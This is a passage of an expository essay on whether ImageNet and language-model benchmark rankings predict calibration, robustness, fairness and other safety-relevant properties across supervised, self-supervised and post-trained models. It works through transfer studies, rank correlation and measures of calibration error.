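# Whether capability benchmark rankings predict safety-relevant behaviour across training methods

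## The question, the training methods and the behaviours to be predicted

A capability benchmark is a fixed test of how well an AI model performs a task, and people mostly use it to rank models. Whether that ranking also predicts which models warn when they may be wrong, cope with damaged inputs, treat different people alike, or refuse to do harm is a separate question. It is harder to answer when the models were trained in different ways.

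*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared fourteen image models. The top two on ImageNet, the best-known test of naming what a photograph shows, were a model trained with category names that people had attached to the photographs, which scored 77.2%, and SwAV, which was trained without those names and scored 75.3%. Both use ResNet-50, a standard network design with about 23.5 million adjustable numbers (weights) in its main body, and both were trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. The ranking measures only how often each model named the object correctly. A hospital adapting one of them to sort photographs of skin, where a confident mistake could delay treatment, could not tell from the 1.9-point lead which model would be more confident when wrong, or which would fail on a blurred picture.

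### How a benchmark produces a ranking

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reduces benchmarking to a single procedure. The data is split into a training set and a test set, model builders do anything they like with the training set, and the resulting models are ranked on the test set. He thinks benchmarks are useful for this ranking more than for any score.

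ImageNet is the classic case. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly competition in which entrants trained their systems on labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, then submitted predictions for new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the version used from 2012 to 2014 has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its five best guesses is right. The percentages for the two ResNets are top-1 accuracy, which is 100% minus the top-1 error.

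*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that every group trained on the same data, so a difference in score pointed to a difference in design. Language models have comparable tests, such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. But the models train mostly on text scraped from the web, and an outsider can't tell how much of it resembled the test. Hardt compares the problem to ranking two students when one of them has crammed for the exam. Image models come first here because researchers can hold their architecture and data fixed while changing the training method.

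### Learning with labels and without them

In supervised pretraining, a network learns to predict the category that a person assigned to each photograph. The network turns the photograph, layer by layer, into a list of numbers (its features, or representation), and a last layer turns these features into a probability for each category. A loss function measures how little probability the network gave to the assigned category, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. This cycle repeats over the whole dataset many times, and the network ends up with whatever features help to tell those categories apart.

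Self-supervised pretraining also adjusts the network to reduce a loss, but it takes the right answer from the data itself. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this artificial exercise a pretext task, which is the usual term. Researchers use the task only for the features that the network learns by doing it.

In contrastive methods the exercise is to find a partner. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The network turns every copy into a vector *z*. With 4,096 photographs in a batch there are 8,192 copies, so each copy *i* has one partner *j* among 8,191 candidates, and the loss for the pair is

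loss(*i*, *j*) = −log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over all copies except *i*, and the constant τ (the temperature) sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. The loss falls as partners move together and strangers move apart. The colour distortion matters a good deal, since without it a network could match two crops by their colours alone and learn little about objects.

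SwAV, the runner-up above, belongs to the clustering family. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) replace the pairwise comparisons with prototypes, which are vectors that the network learns along with its weights. Each altered copy of an image gets a code recording how strongly it belongs to each prototype, and the network learns to predict each copy's code from the other copy's features. A rule that spreads each batch evenly over the prototypes prevents the trivial solution in which every image has the same code. Some related methods, such as BYOL, match two copies without prototypes or comparisons with other images, and avoid the trivial solution by treating the two copies asymmetrically.

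In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) pretrain a vision model by masked reconstruction. They cut each photograph into 196 patches, hide about 75% at random and pass only the remaining 49 to the main network, the encoder. A small second network, the decoder, fills in the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. They discard the decoder after pretraining.

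The training task affects which features a network learns. Caron and colleagues point out that the choice of image transformations determines what the features ignore. Training a network to match a photograph with a recoloured copy therefore encourages it to discard colour, while training it to tell two species of bird apart can encourage it to keep colour. Both networks may score well on ImageNet, and by 2025 they often did. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) shows self-supervised models reaching the same ImageNet plateau as models trained with labels or captions.

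Self-supervised pretraining uses no category names, so the network can't assign images to categories until someone adds a classifier. In linear evaluation, researchers freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on its features. In fine-tuning, they continue training on the new data, usually adjusting all the weights. The two scores can differ widely. He and colleagues report 73.5% on ImageNet under linear evaluation and 84.9% after fine-tuning for the same pretrained network, so a ranking means little unless the reader knows which procedure produced it. The two ResNet figures come from linear evaluation, so SwAV's score depends on labels, but only through the last layer. Researchers can also use either procedure for transfer, which means reusing a pretrained network on a task or dataset that its pretraining did not cover. The hospital has this kind of reuse in mind.

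### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Language models also begin with self-supervised training. The developer trains the model on text, using a loss that penalises it for giving low probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model does little except continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

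Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token loss to selected examples of requests with good answers. Learning from preferences starts with people, or other models, choosing the better of two answers. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

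expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. (Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the pairs.) Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and that a model can over-optimise it. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the judge with a check, for instance whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

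Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a full pipeline of this kind in *Olmo 3*, with the data and intermediate models from every stage. They made several variants from one base model: a Think variant that reasons at length before answering, an Instruct variant that answers directly, and several RL-Zero variants trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Variants like these are the closest language-model equivalent of the two ResNets because they share an architecture and pretraining data, while most language models in a public ranking share neither. Lambert describes some 2026 recipes that distil several specialist models into one, which makes it unclear how to classify the resulting model's training method.

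### Three kinds of safety-relevant behaviour

"Safety" covers properties with little in common. For the purpose of prediction from capability, they fall into reliability, disposition and hazardous ability.

Reliability concerns whether a model's performance stays good where people depend on it, and it includes calibration, robustness and fairness. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Calibration error is the gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) measures robustness by the relative drop, which is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses on corrupted inputs. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 25%. Fairness here means similar performance for different groups of people.

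It is reasonable to expect reliability to improve with capability, because the training loss rewards accurate probabilities, better features may survive noise, and a model that makes almost no errors can't make many more for one group than for another. But a network can also lower its training loss by growing more confident about images it already classifies correctly, which can make it overconfident on new ones. Extra accuracy can come from cues that disappear when images are corrupted. If a new model cuts the majority group's error rate from 10% to 5% but leaves a minority group's at 20%, average accuracy rises while the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. Calibration may also change without affecting a model's rank, because a developer can rescale the model's confidence without changing its top predictions.

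A model's disposition is what it tends to do when it could do several things. This includes whether it reports what its evidence supports or what pleases the user, whether it refuses a dangerous request, and whether it takes a harmful shortcut in a task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Its battery scores responses against intervals on a scale from −3 to +3, which suits traits that can be excessive as well as deficient. For example, a model that refuses every request does no harm but is useless. Disposition measurement is less mature than capability measurement, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that most existing indicators only count instances of a tendency, without the kind of formal model that capability testing now has.

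A more capable language model may follow rules about honesty better because it understands them better, and may recognise a dangerous request that is worded innocently. The same competence makes it better at misleading a user, or at completing a harmful task once it has agreed to it. A model's disposition may also not change as capability rises, because post-training can change what a model is willing to say without changing its answers to multiple-choice questions.

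A model has hazardous ability if it can help with something dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers always to assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hazardous ability will usually rise with capability, because much of what a chemist or a security engineer knows can also be used for harm. But it could stay flat while a model improves at unrelated work, or fall if a developer removes dangerous material from the training data. Refusals make it harder to measure, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge.

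According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code classes offensive cyber skill as a capability, and unreliability, discriminatory bias and misalignment as propensities. When studying correlations with capability, though, it is better to separate reliability measures such as calibration from dispositions such as honesty. Accuracy and calibration are calculated from the same predictions on the same images, so some relation between them is almost inevitable. A test of honesty uses different prompts and a different standard of success, so any correlation with capability must have another cause.

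### Measuring agreement between two orders

The usual measure of agreement between rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an audit of 56 benchmarks, uses it to compare the orders in which different tests place models. Rank the *n* models on each test, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

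The result is +1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other; values near 0 mean no consistent relation. The formula assumes that no models tie. If some do, each tied model gets the average of the ranks they share, and the result is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

Here are four invented models, with rank 1 for the highest accuracy and for the lowest calibration error:

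| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Calibration error | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 6% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 77% | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 74% | 3 | 4% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 9% | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The correlation is positive, but the most accurate model had three times the calibration error of the runner-up. With only four models, 9 of the 24 possible calibration orders would give a ρ of 0.4 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation this high more than a third of the time.

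Because ρ uses only ranks, a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points. The sign of ρ depends on which end of each scale gets rank 1, and on some scales, such as calibration error, lower is better. A positive correlation between capability and hazardous ability is bad for safety.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Capability predicts safety" can mean that higher-ranked models in a panel tend to behave more safely, which is a correlation pooled across all the models. It can also mean that the relation holds among models trained in the same way, which is a within-method correlation. Or it can mean that we can forecast how safely a new model trained in a different way will behave from its capability rank.

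A positive correlation between capability and safety across all models does not imply a positive correlation within each training method. In a hypothetical set of six models, the three most capable were trained by method X and the other three by method Y. From most to least capable, their safety ranks are 3, 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4, where 1 is the safest. The pooled rank correlation (ρ) is +0.54, but within each method it is −1, so the more capable models behave worse. The pooled correlation is positive only because X models are both more capable and safer than Y models. A developer who already uses X would be wrong to expect a more capable model to be safer.

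Answering the first two questions does not answer the third. A relation could hold in the pool and within both X and Y, yet fail for a model trained by method Z, which might raise capability through features or rewards that neither X nor Y produced. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, separates similar questions by computing correlations over its whole panel, within each developer's models, and on models added later. But a developer is only a rough proxy for a training method, and a later model may not have been trained in a new way, so this design does not directly test whether a relation holds for a new training method.

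The hospital's two networks were trained by different methods, so it can't choose between them using a within-method correlation, however strong. A correlation pooled across methods could help if it reflects differences between the methods and not just differences between weak and strong models. If next year's candidate were trained by a third method, the hospital would need the forecast.

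## Does ImageNet rank predict performance on other tasks?

Before asking about safety, the hospital would want to know whether the network that does better on ImageNet will also be more accurate on photographs of skin. If ImageNet rank does not predict accuracy on a new task, there is less reason to expect it to predict calibration or fairness there. It might still predict them for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but that would need separate evidence.

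The most controlled comparisons date from 2018 to 2022 and use networks that are weak by today's standards. They are still useful because the researchers held either the training settings or the architecture fixed, which is rare in comparisons of newer models.

### Sixteen networks trained the same way

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks of different designs, all trained with labels, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The released versions had been trained in different ways, so the researchers retrained all 16 with the same settings. They then transferred each network to 12 other datasets, with subjects including foods, car models, cat and dog breeds, textures and scenes.

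They measured agreement with Pearson's *r*, which runs from −1 to +1 like Spearman's ρ but uses the scores themselves, not just their order. Before computing *r*, they converted each accuracy *p* to its log odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because a gain from 98% to 99% halves the errors while a gain from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and a linear classifier, and 0.96 with fine-tuning. In 2018, the ImageNet ranking was an excellent guide for choosing among supervised networks to classify ordinary photographs.

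Some of the advantage came from the designs themselves rather than from what the networks had learned on ImageNet. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same designs from scratch on each new dataset, *r* was still 0.55. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images, a correlation that could easily be due to chance.

The 0.99 correlation depends heavily on the retraining. With the makers' released versions, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced this to four choices in a recipe that other makers had copied from Inception, a popular family of networks. Two of them are regularisers, methods that limit how closely a network fits its training data to try to improve its results on new data. Label smoothing trains the network towards, say, 90% confidence in the right category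 instead of 100%, and dropout switches off random units during training. The recipe also added a classifier partway through the network and left out a scaling parameter in its normalisation layers.

These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the regularisers tended to raise it. But the settings' effect on transfer with frozen features was about as large as the gap between the best and worst retrained networks. Two supervised networks can therefore have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different transfer performance with frozen features, because of settings that a leaderboard does not list. The settings mattered much less after fine-tuning, presumably because the network could then relearn the features it needed.

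### One architecture, fourteen ways of training it

Ericsson and colleagues varied the training method instead. They transferred the released versions of 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s and a supervised one, all pretrained on the same photographs, to 40 tasks. They tried both linear evaluation and fine-tuning on the eleven datasets that Kornblith and colleagues had also used.

They also ran few-shot tests, in which a classifier gets only a few labelled images (20 for each of five classes in the main version) and assigns a new image to the class whose average features are closest. Some of these tests used images much less like ImageNet's: diseased crops, satellite pictures, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The remaining tasks were object detection, which draws a box around each object; segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel; and surface normal estimation, which predicts which way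 each visible surface faces.

The supervised network ranked first of the 14 on ImageNet but fifth on average under linear evaluation on other datasets. It averaged 73.75%, compared with 77.97% for SwAV and 78.92% for DeepCluster-v2, a related clustering method. It was furthest behind the leader on aircraft and cars, by more than ten points. After fine-tuning, however, it was the most accurate of the 14 on aircraft. It also ranked first in eight of the ten few-shot tests on ImageNet-like data, leading by almost 12 points on cars.

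A plausible reason for the few-shot result is that training with category names makes the network represent photographs of the same category similarly, which helps a classifier that only compares averages. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled images can use finer differences, some of which supervised training may have reduced. Even if this explanation is wrong, the supervised network's rank depends on how much labelled data the user has and how they use it.

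The table gives each task's rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show the top network on the task, with its ImageNet rank, and the supervised network's rank on the task.

| Task | ρ, all 14 | ρ, 13 self-supervised | Leader (ImageNet place) | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, linear evaluation | 0.86 | 0.89 | DeepCluster-v2 (3rd) | 5th |
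| Classification, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.78 | DeepCluster-v2 (3rd) | 4th |
| Few-shot, ImageNet-like images | 0.85 | 0.81 | Supervised (1st) | 1st |
| Few-shot, skin lesions | −0.20 | −0.16 | MoCo-v1 (13th) | 9th |
| Detection, mostly frozen network | 0.53 | 0.50 | SimCLR-v2 (7th) | 4th |
| Detection, fine-tuned | 0.31 | 0.27 | BYOL (4th) | 4th |
| Surface normals | 0.53 | 0.55 | SimCLR-v2 (7th) | 7th |
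| Segmentation | 0.01 | 0.19 | PCL-v1 (12th) | 13th |

The correlations that Ericsson and colleagues report evidently include the supervised network. For instance, they report *r* = 0.09 between ImageNet accuracy and how widely a network's attention spreads over an image, but the correlation is about 0.2 without the supervised network. Including it makes little difference for most tasks. The exception is segmentation, where the supervised network came next to last despite leading on ImageNet. Excluding it raises Pearson's *r* for segmentation from about 0.2 to 0.5.

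ImageNet rank therefore predicted performance well across training methods when the new task was also to name objects in ordinary photographs. But much of the high correlation comes from a group of weak networks. The five lowest on ImageNet had all trained for 200 passes over the photographs, while the other self-supervised networks had trained for 400 to 1,000, and shorter training would be expected to lower scores on most tasks. Among the ten networks above 65% on ImageNet, the group from which someone would normally choose, ρ falls to 0.65 for linear evaluation. For detection with a mostly frozen network, it is −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten networks.

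The near-zero correlation for segmentation is also hard to interpret, because the order of eight of the 14 networks may be largely chance. Those eight all scored between 29.4 and 29.8 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, which has a maximum of 100. The supervised network scored 25.6, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

The skin-lesion test is the closest to the hospital's own problem. MoCo-v1, an early contrastive network that scored 60.6% on ImageNet, came first with 53.8%. The supervised network scored 48.8% and SwAV 47.1%, with margins of error of about half a point. Those two finished in the same order as on ImageNet, by a small margin, but their ImageNet rank did not predict that both would trail MoCo-v1, which had scored about 15 points lower there.

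How well ImageNet rank predicts performance varies among types of medical image. Calculated from the same published scores, ρ is 0.51 for chest X-rays, compared with 0.78 for crop diseases and 0.73 for satellite images. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that skin lesions are the exception because they consist of texture without much structure, whereas X-rays contain recognisable shapes. The few-shot tests use little data and frozen features, so the models might rank differently for a hospital with thousands of labelled photographs.

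### Colour, attention and the diversity of features

Ericsson and colleagues also examined what information the features retain. They passed a photograph through a frozen network, then trained a second network to produce an image with the same features. If the reconstruction has the wrong colours, the features probably hold little information about colour. Reconstructions from the supervised network looked closest to the originals and generally had cleaner colours. The researchers attribute this to the strong colour distortion used in self-supervised training, and warn against using self-supervised features where colour is critical.

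The warning is sensible, but the explanation looks incomplete. InfoMin, a contrastive network trained with colour distortion, had smaller reconstruction errors than the supervised network in the red, green and blue channels. Colour also doesn't explain the skin-lesion results. MoCo-v1 had the second-largest red-channel error of the 14 networks but ranked first on skin lesions, while InfoMin ranked eleventh.

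To measure attention, they slid a small mask across each image and recorded how much the features changed at each position. A large change means the network depends on that part of the image. Most of the self-supervised networks depended on wider areas than the supervised one did. In one photograph of an aircraft, the supervised features depended mainly on the sky, which may explain why the supervised network did badly on aircraft under linear evaluation.

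Breadth of attention was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy. Its correlation with linear evaluation accuracy on other tasks was 0.38, which could well be chance with only 14 networks. The researchers suggest that broad attention may also help calibration, but they did not test that directly.

Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, found that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other tasks much less well when the comparison includes both supervised and self-supervised models. To rank models better, they proposed multiplying ImageNet accuracy by the diversity of a model's features.

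Each unit in a network has a list of weights, which defines a direction in space. The main measure of diversity merges units with similar directions and divides the number of remaining clusters by the number of units, so a network with many near-identical units scores low. The score is averaged across layers and several similarity thresholds. Across 40 models, the product of accuracy and diversity had a rank correlation of 0.93 with performance after fine-tuning. For linear evaluation, the highest correlation was 0.91, using a second measure of diversity that counts how many independent directions the weights span.

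Their most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained a self-supervised network further on ImageNet's labels, updating the body of the network only once for every *T* updates of its classifier. With a larger *T*, the labels change the features more slowly. Starting from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, *T* = 1 and *T* = 4 produced ResNet-50s with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.6% and 77.5%, but their transfer scores under linear evaluation on 14 other datasets were 13.1 and 22.6. The average model scores about zero on this transfer scale, and an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 with 78.7% on ImageNet scored 7.3.

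These two networks share an architecture, starting point, photographs and labels, so the comparison has unusually few confounders. It supports the finding of Kornblith and colleagues that a change in the training recipe can alter the features considerably without changing ImageNet accuracy.

The evidence that diversity is the cause is weaker. Injecting labels more slowly did not always help. With MoCo-v2 and SimCLR, *T* = 1 transferred better, which the researchers attribute to those networks' low initial diversity. The panel of 40 also includes variants the team made by this method, so it is unclear how well the product would rank other people's models. Nayman and colleagues also note that rescaling weights can raise the diversity score without really changing what the network does.

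### Images from clinics, laboratories and the wild

The datasets behind the 0.99 had something in common. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 had come from the web, as ImageNet's photographs had. They therefore fine-tuned 19 ImageNet architectures, with careful tuning for each one, on six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, the relation was weak everywhere:

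| Dataset | Correlation | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The gains are in points from 0 to 100 on each dataset's own performance measure. Melanoma detection has the highest correlation with ImageNet performance, but a network that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored only half a point higher on melanoma detection.

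Excluding the weaker models lowers any correlation, because it leaves less variation to explain. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 2018 networks were also all above 70% and still gave a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning. It may matter more that the 0.96 is for an average over 12 datasets, which smooths out the noise in each one, while Fang and colleagues calculate a separate correlation for each dataset.

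Fang and colleagues chose four datasets from public competitions partly to check whether the models had reached the limit of what anyone could achieve, which would also explain the results. For diabetic eye disease, the winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' gradings. By adding training data, enlarging the images and altering them more during training, the researchers raised an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.896, the same score as a network with clearly higher ImageNet accuracy. So there was room for improvement, but it didn't come from using a better ImageNet architecture.

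How much a dataset differs from ImageNet does not fully explain the pattern either. The largest gains came on microscope images of proteins in cells, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs.

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) found that ImageNet rank predicts rank on other datasets well among self-supervised models. The study transferred 26 such models, all pretrained on ImageNet, to eleven classification datasets. The models' ranking by ImageNet accuracy under linear evaluation had an average correlation of 0.85 with their rankings on those datasets, close to the 0.89 for the 13 self-supervised networks in the earlier comparison.

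Accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a worse predictor. For people who intend to fine-tune on their own data, the best predictor was ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning on only 10% or 1% of the labels. But the panel contains no supervised models, and most of the datasets show everyday objects, animals or plants, so the results provide little evidence about whether one can compare a self-supervised network with a supervised one, or about medical images.

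*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 models, some trained on labelled images, some on unlabelled images and some on images with captions. Stevens froze the models and fitted simple classifiers for nine ecological tasks, such as identifying pressed plants, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying animal behaviour in drone footage. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average result on these tasks was 0.55, and ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance.

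Among models above 75% on ImageNet, ρ was 0.42. Its confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 0.65, so the decline from 0.55 is uncertain. Stevens estimates that ImageNet ranks the worse of two models higher 22% of the time over the whole panel and about 30% of the time in the upper group. These estimates use the formula ½(1 − ρ), which is exact only with Kendall's tau in place of ρ. Tau is another rank correlation and is usually smaller, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

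In the panel, DINOv2, which is self-supervised, and AIMv2, which learned to predict both image patches and text, each scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but they averaged 41.7 and 36.9 respectively on the ecological tasks. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of organisms, also averaged 41.7 on those tasks, despite scoring only 80.0% on ImageNet. However, SigLIP 2 was the best model on both ImageNet and the ecological tasks. The models differ in size and training data as well as training method, so this comparison shows how well a public ranking predicts performance on other tasks, but not why its predictions fail.

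### The ranking after self-supervision caught up

By 2025 the main training methods were within about a point of each other on ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues report 88.4% under linear evaluation for DINOv3, which learned from images alone. The text-supervised models PEcore and SigLIP 2, which learned from images with captions, reached 89.3% and 89.1%. The best supervised model, ViT-22B, reached 89.5%, but its developers used a slightly different procedure, so a difference of a point means little.

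The same models' results differed widely on other tasks. In this table, "species" means identifying plants and animals. Higher is better for segmentation, and lower is better for depth error, which measures mistakes in estimating how far away things are.

| Model | Training | ImageNet | Species | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | captions | 89.3% | 87.0% | 38.9 | 0.590 |
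| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1% | 82.7% | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4% | 89.8% | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | distilled from several models | 88.0% | 83.7% | 53.0 | 0.340 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3% | 86.1% | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| Web-DINO | images alone | 85.9% | 74.1% | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| Franca | images alone | 84.8% | 70.6% | 46.3 | 0.445 |

PEcore leads on ImageNet but comes last on segmentation and depth. Across the seven models, ImageNet accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.68 with species accuracy, −0.25 with segmentation and −0.32 with depth. Seven models are too few to rule out chance for any of these correlations. Among the four models trained on images alone, the correlation with segmentation is +0.8. A developer of self-supervised models might therefore reasonably use ImageNet accuracy to predict segmentation performance, but it would mislead a buyer comparing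 those models with caption-trained ones.

Classification and segmentation performance can move in opposite directions even within a single training run. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed 16 self-supervised methods through pretraining. Classification kept improving, but segmentation peaked and then declined. Unfamiliar images do not explain the decline, because DINO's final version was still 4.0 points below its best earlier version on segmentation when they trained and tested it on the same collection of photographs. Of two snapshots from late in such a run, the one that ranks higher on ImageNet is likely to be worse at segmentation.

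Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to two changes in the features for individual image patches. With some methods, the features come to vary in fewer directions. With others, patches of different categories become harder to tell apart. Neither change necessarily hurts a classifier that uses a single summary of the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained larger models for longer, and they added a training phase to DINOv3 to counter it. DINOv3's lead on segmentation is therefore partly a result of that phase, and not an automatic benefit of self-supervision.

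*Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a study from University College London, applies a similar idea to medicine. It compares a model pretrained by masked reconstruction with a contrastive one on five prostate MRI tasks. Pretraining helped more when it suited the task, as judged by how little the features changed during fine-tuning. With only two models, this is suggestive at best. The measure also has limited use as a forecast, because a hospital would have to fine-tune both models to calculate it and could then compare their accuracy directly.

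## Does rank predict whether a model knows when it may be wrong?

Whichever network the hospital chooses, some of its diagnoses will be wrong. The hospital can limit the damage by sending every photograph on which the network has low confidence to a dermatologist. This works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong, and setting a sensible cut-off is easier if the network is well calibrated. A photograph may also show a skin condition that was not among the network's training categories. Every diagnosis the network can give is then wrong, and the hospital can catch the error only if the network's confidence is low.

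Studies disagree widely on whether more accurate models are better at indicating when they may be wrong, partly because the studies measure different things and call them all calibration.

### Three measures of calibration

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's *N* predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width. For each bin *j*, which holds *n*ⱼ predictions, they compare the share that were right (accⱼ) with the average confidence (confⱼ), and then average the gaps:

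ECE = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) |accⱼ − confⱼ|.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root of the result, so large gaps count for more. If half of a model's predictions have no gap and the other half have a gap of 10 points, its ECE is 5 points and its RMS error is about 7.

The Brier score needs no bins. In its simplest form it is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for all three measures. The Brier score splits into two terms:

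Brier = average of (acc − conf)² + average of acc × (1 − acc),

where acc is now the share of right answers among predictions with the same confidence. The calibration term on the left is the square of the RMS error. The refinement term on the right does not depend on whether the confidence was accurate, and it shrinks as the share of right answers approaches 100%.

Two invented models show the consequence:

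| Model | Right | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | always 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and model A is off by 10 points, yet A has the better Brier score. To score as badly as B, model A would have to be off by 39 points, for instance by assigning 51% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. Ordinary differences in accuracy therefore affect the Brier score much more than ordinary differences in calibration do.

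Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Safetywashing*, a study of how closely safety test results correlate with capability. They compared accuracy with both measures for 44 image classifiers, 26 chat models and 27 base models. A positive correlation here means more accurate models had better scores.

| Models and test | Accuracy and Brier score | Accuracy and RMS error |
|---|---|---|
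| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 0.985 | 0.152 |
| Chat models, MMLU | 0.955 | 0.201 |
| Base models, MMLU | 0.986 | 0.025 |

Accuracy rank closely matches calibration rank when calibration is measured by Brier score, but only weakly, if at all, when it is measured by RMS error. The results changed little when the researchers used other question sets, including one of medical exam questions. The panels are small, though. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55, so the chat-model result rules out a close relation but not a moderate one.

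Ren and colleagues recommend RMS error for comparing different models, since the Brier score mostly reflects their accuracy. RMS error is a good choice for measuring calibration alone, but the hospital also needs confidence that separates good answers from doubtful ones, which the refinement term measures. Suppose a model C is right 60% of the time, like B, but has 90% confidence in half of its answers and 30% in the rest, and is right at those rates. B and C both have an RMS error of zero, but C's refinement term is only 0.15 because its confidence separates the two groups. The hospital could refer C's doubtful half to a dermatologist, whereas B's confidence would give it no way to choose which photographs to refer.

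### What post-training does to confidence

The chat models in the same study were worse calibrated than the base models, with an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average. The correlation between calibration error and accuracy stayed low.

One possible reason is that the next-token loss rewards calibration, since it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. The objective in reinforcement learning, expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model), does not reward calibration. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%, and the starting model gives exactly those probabilities. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, A earns 0.4 more than B on average. The objective is then highest when the odds of A against B are exp(0.4/β) times what they were. With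 β = 0.2, the odds go from 7:3 to about 17:1, so the model gives A a probability of about 95%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

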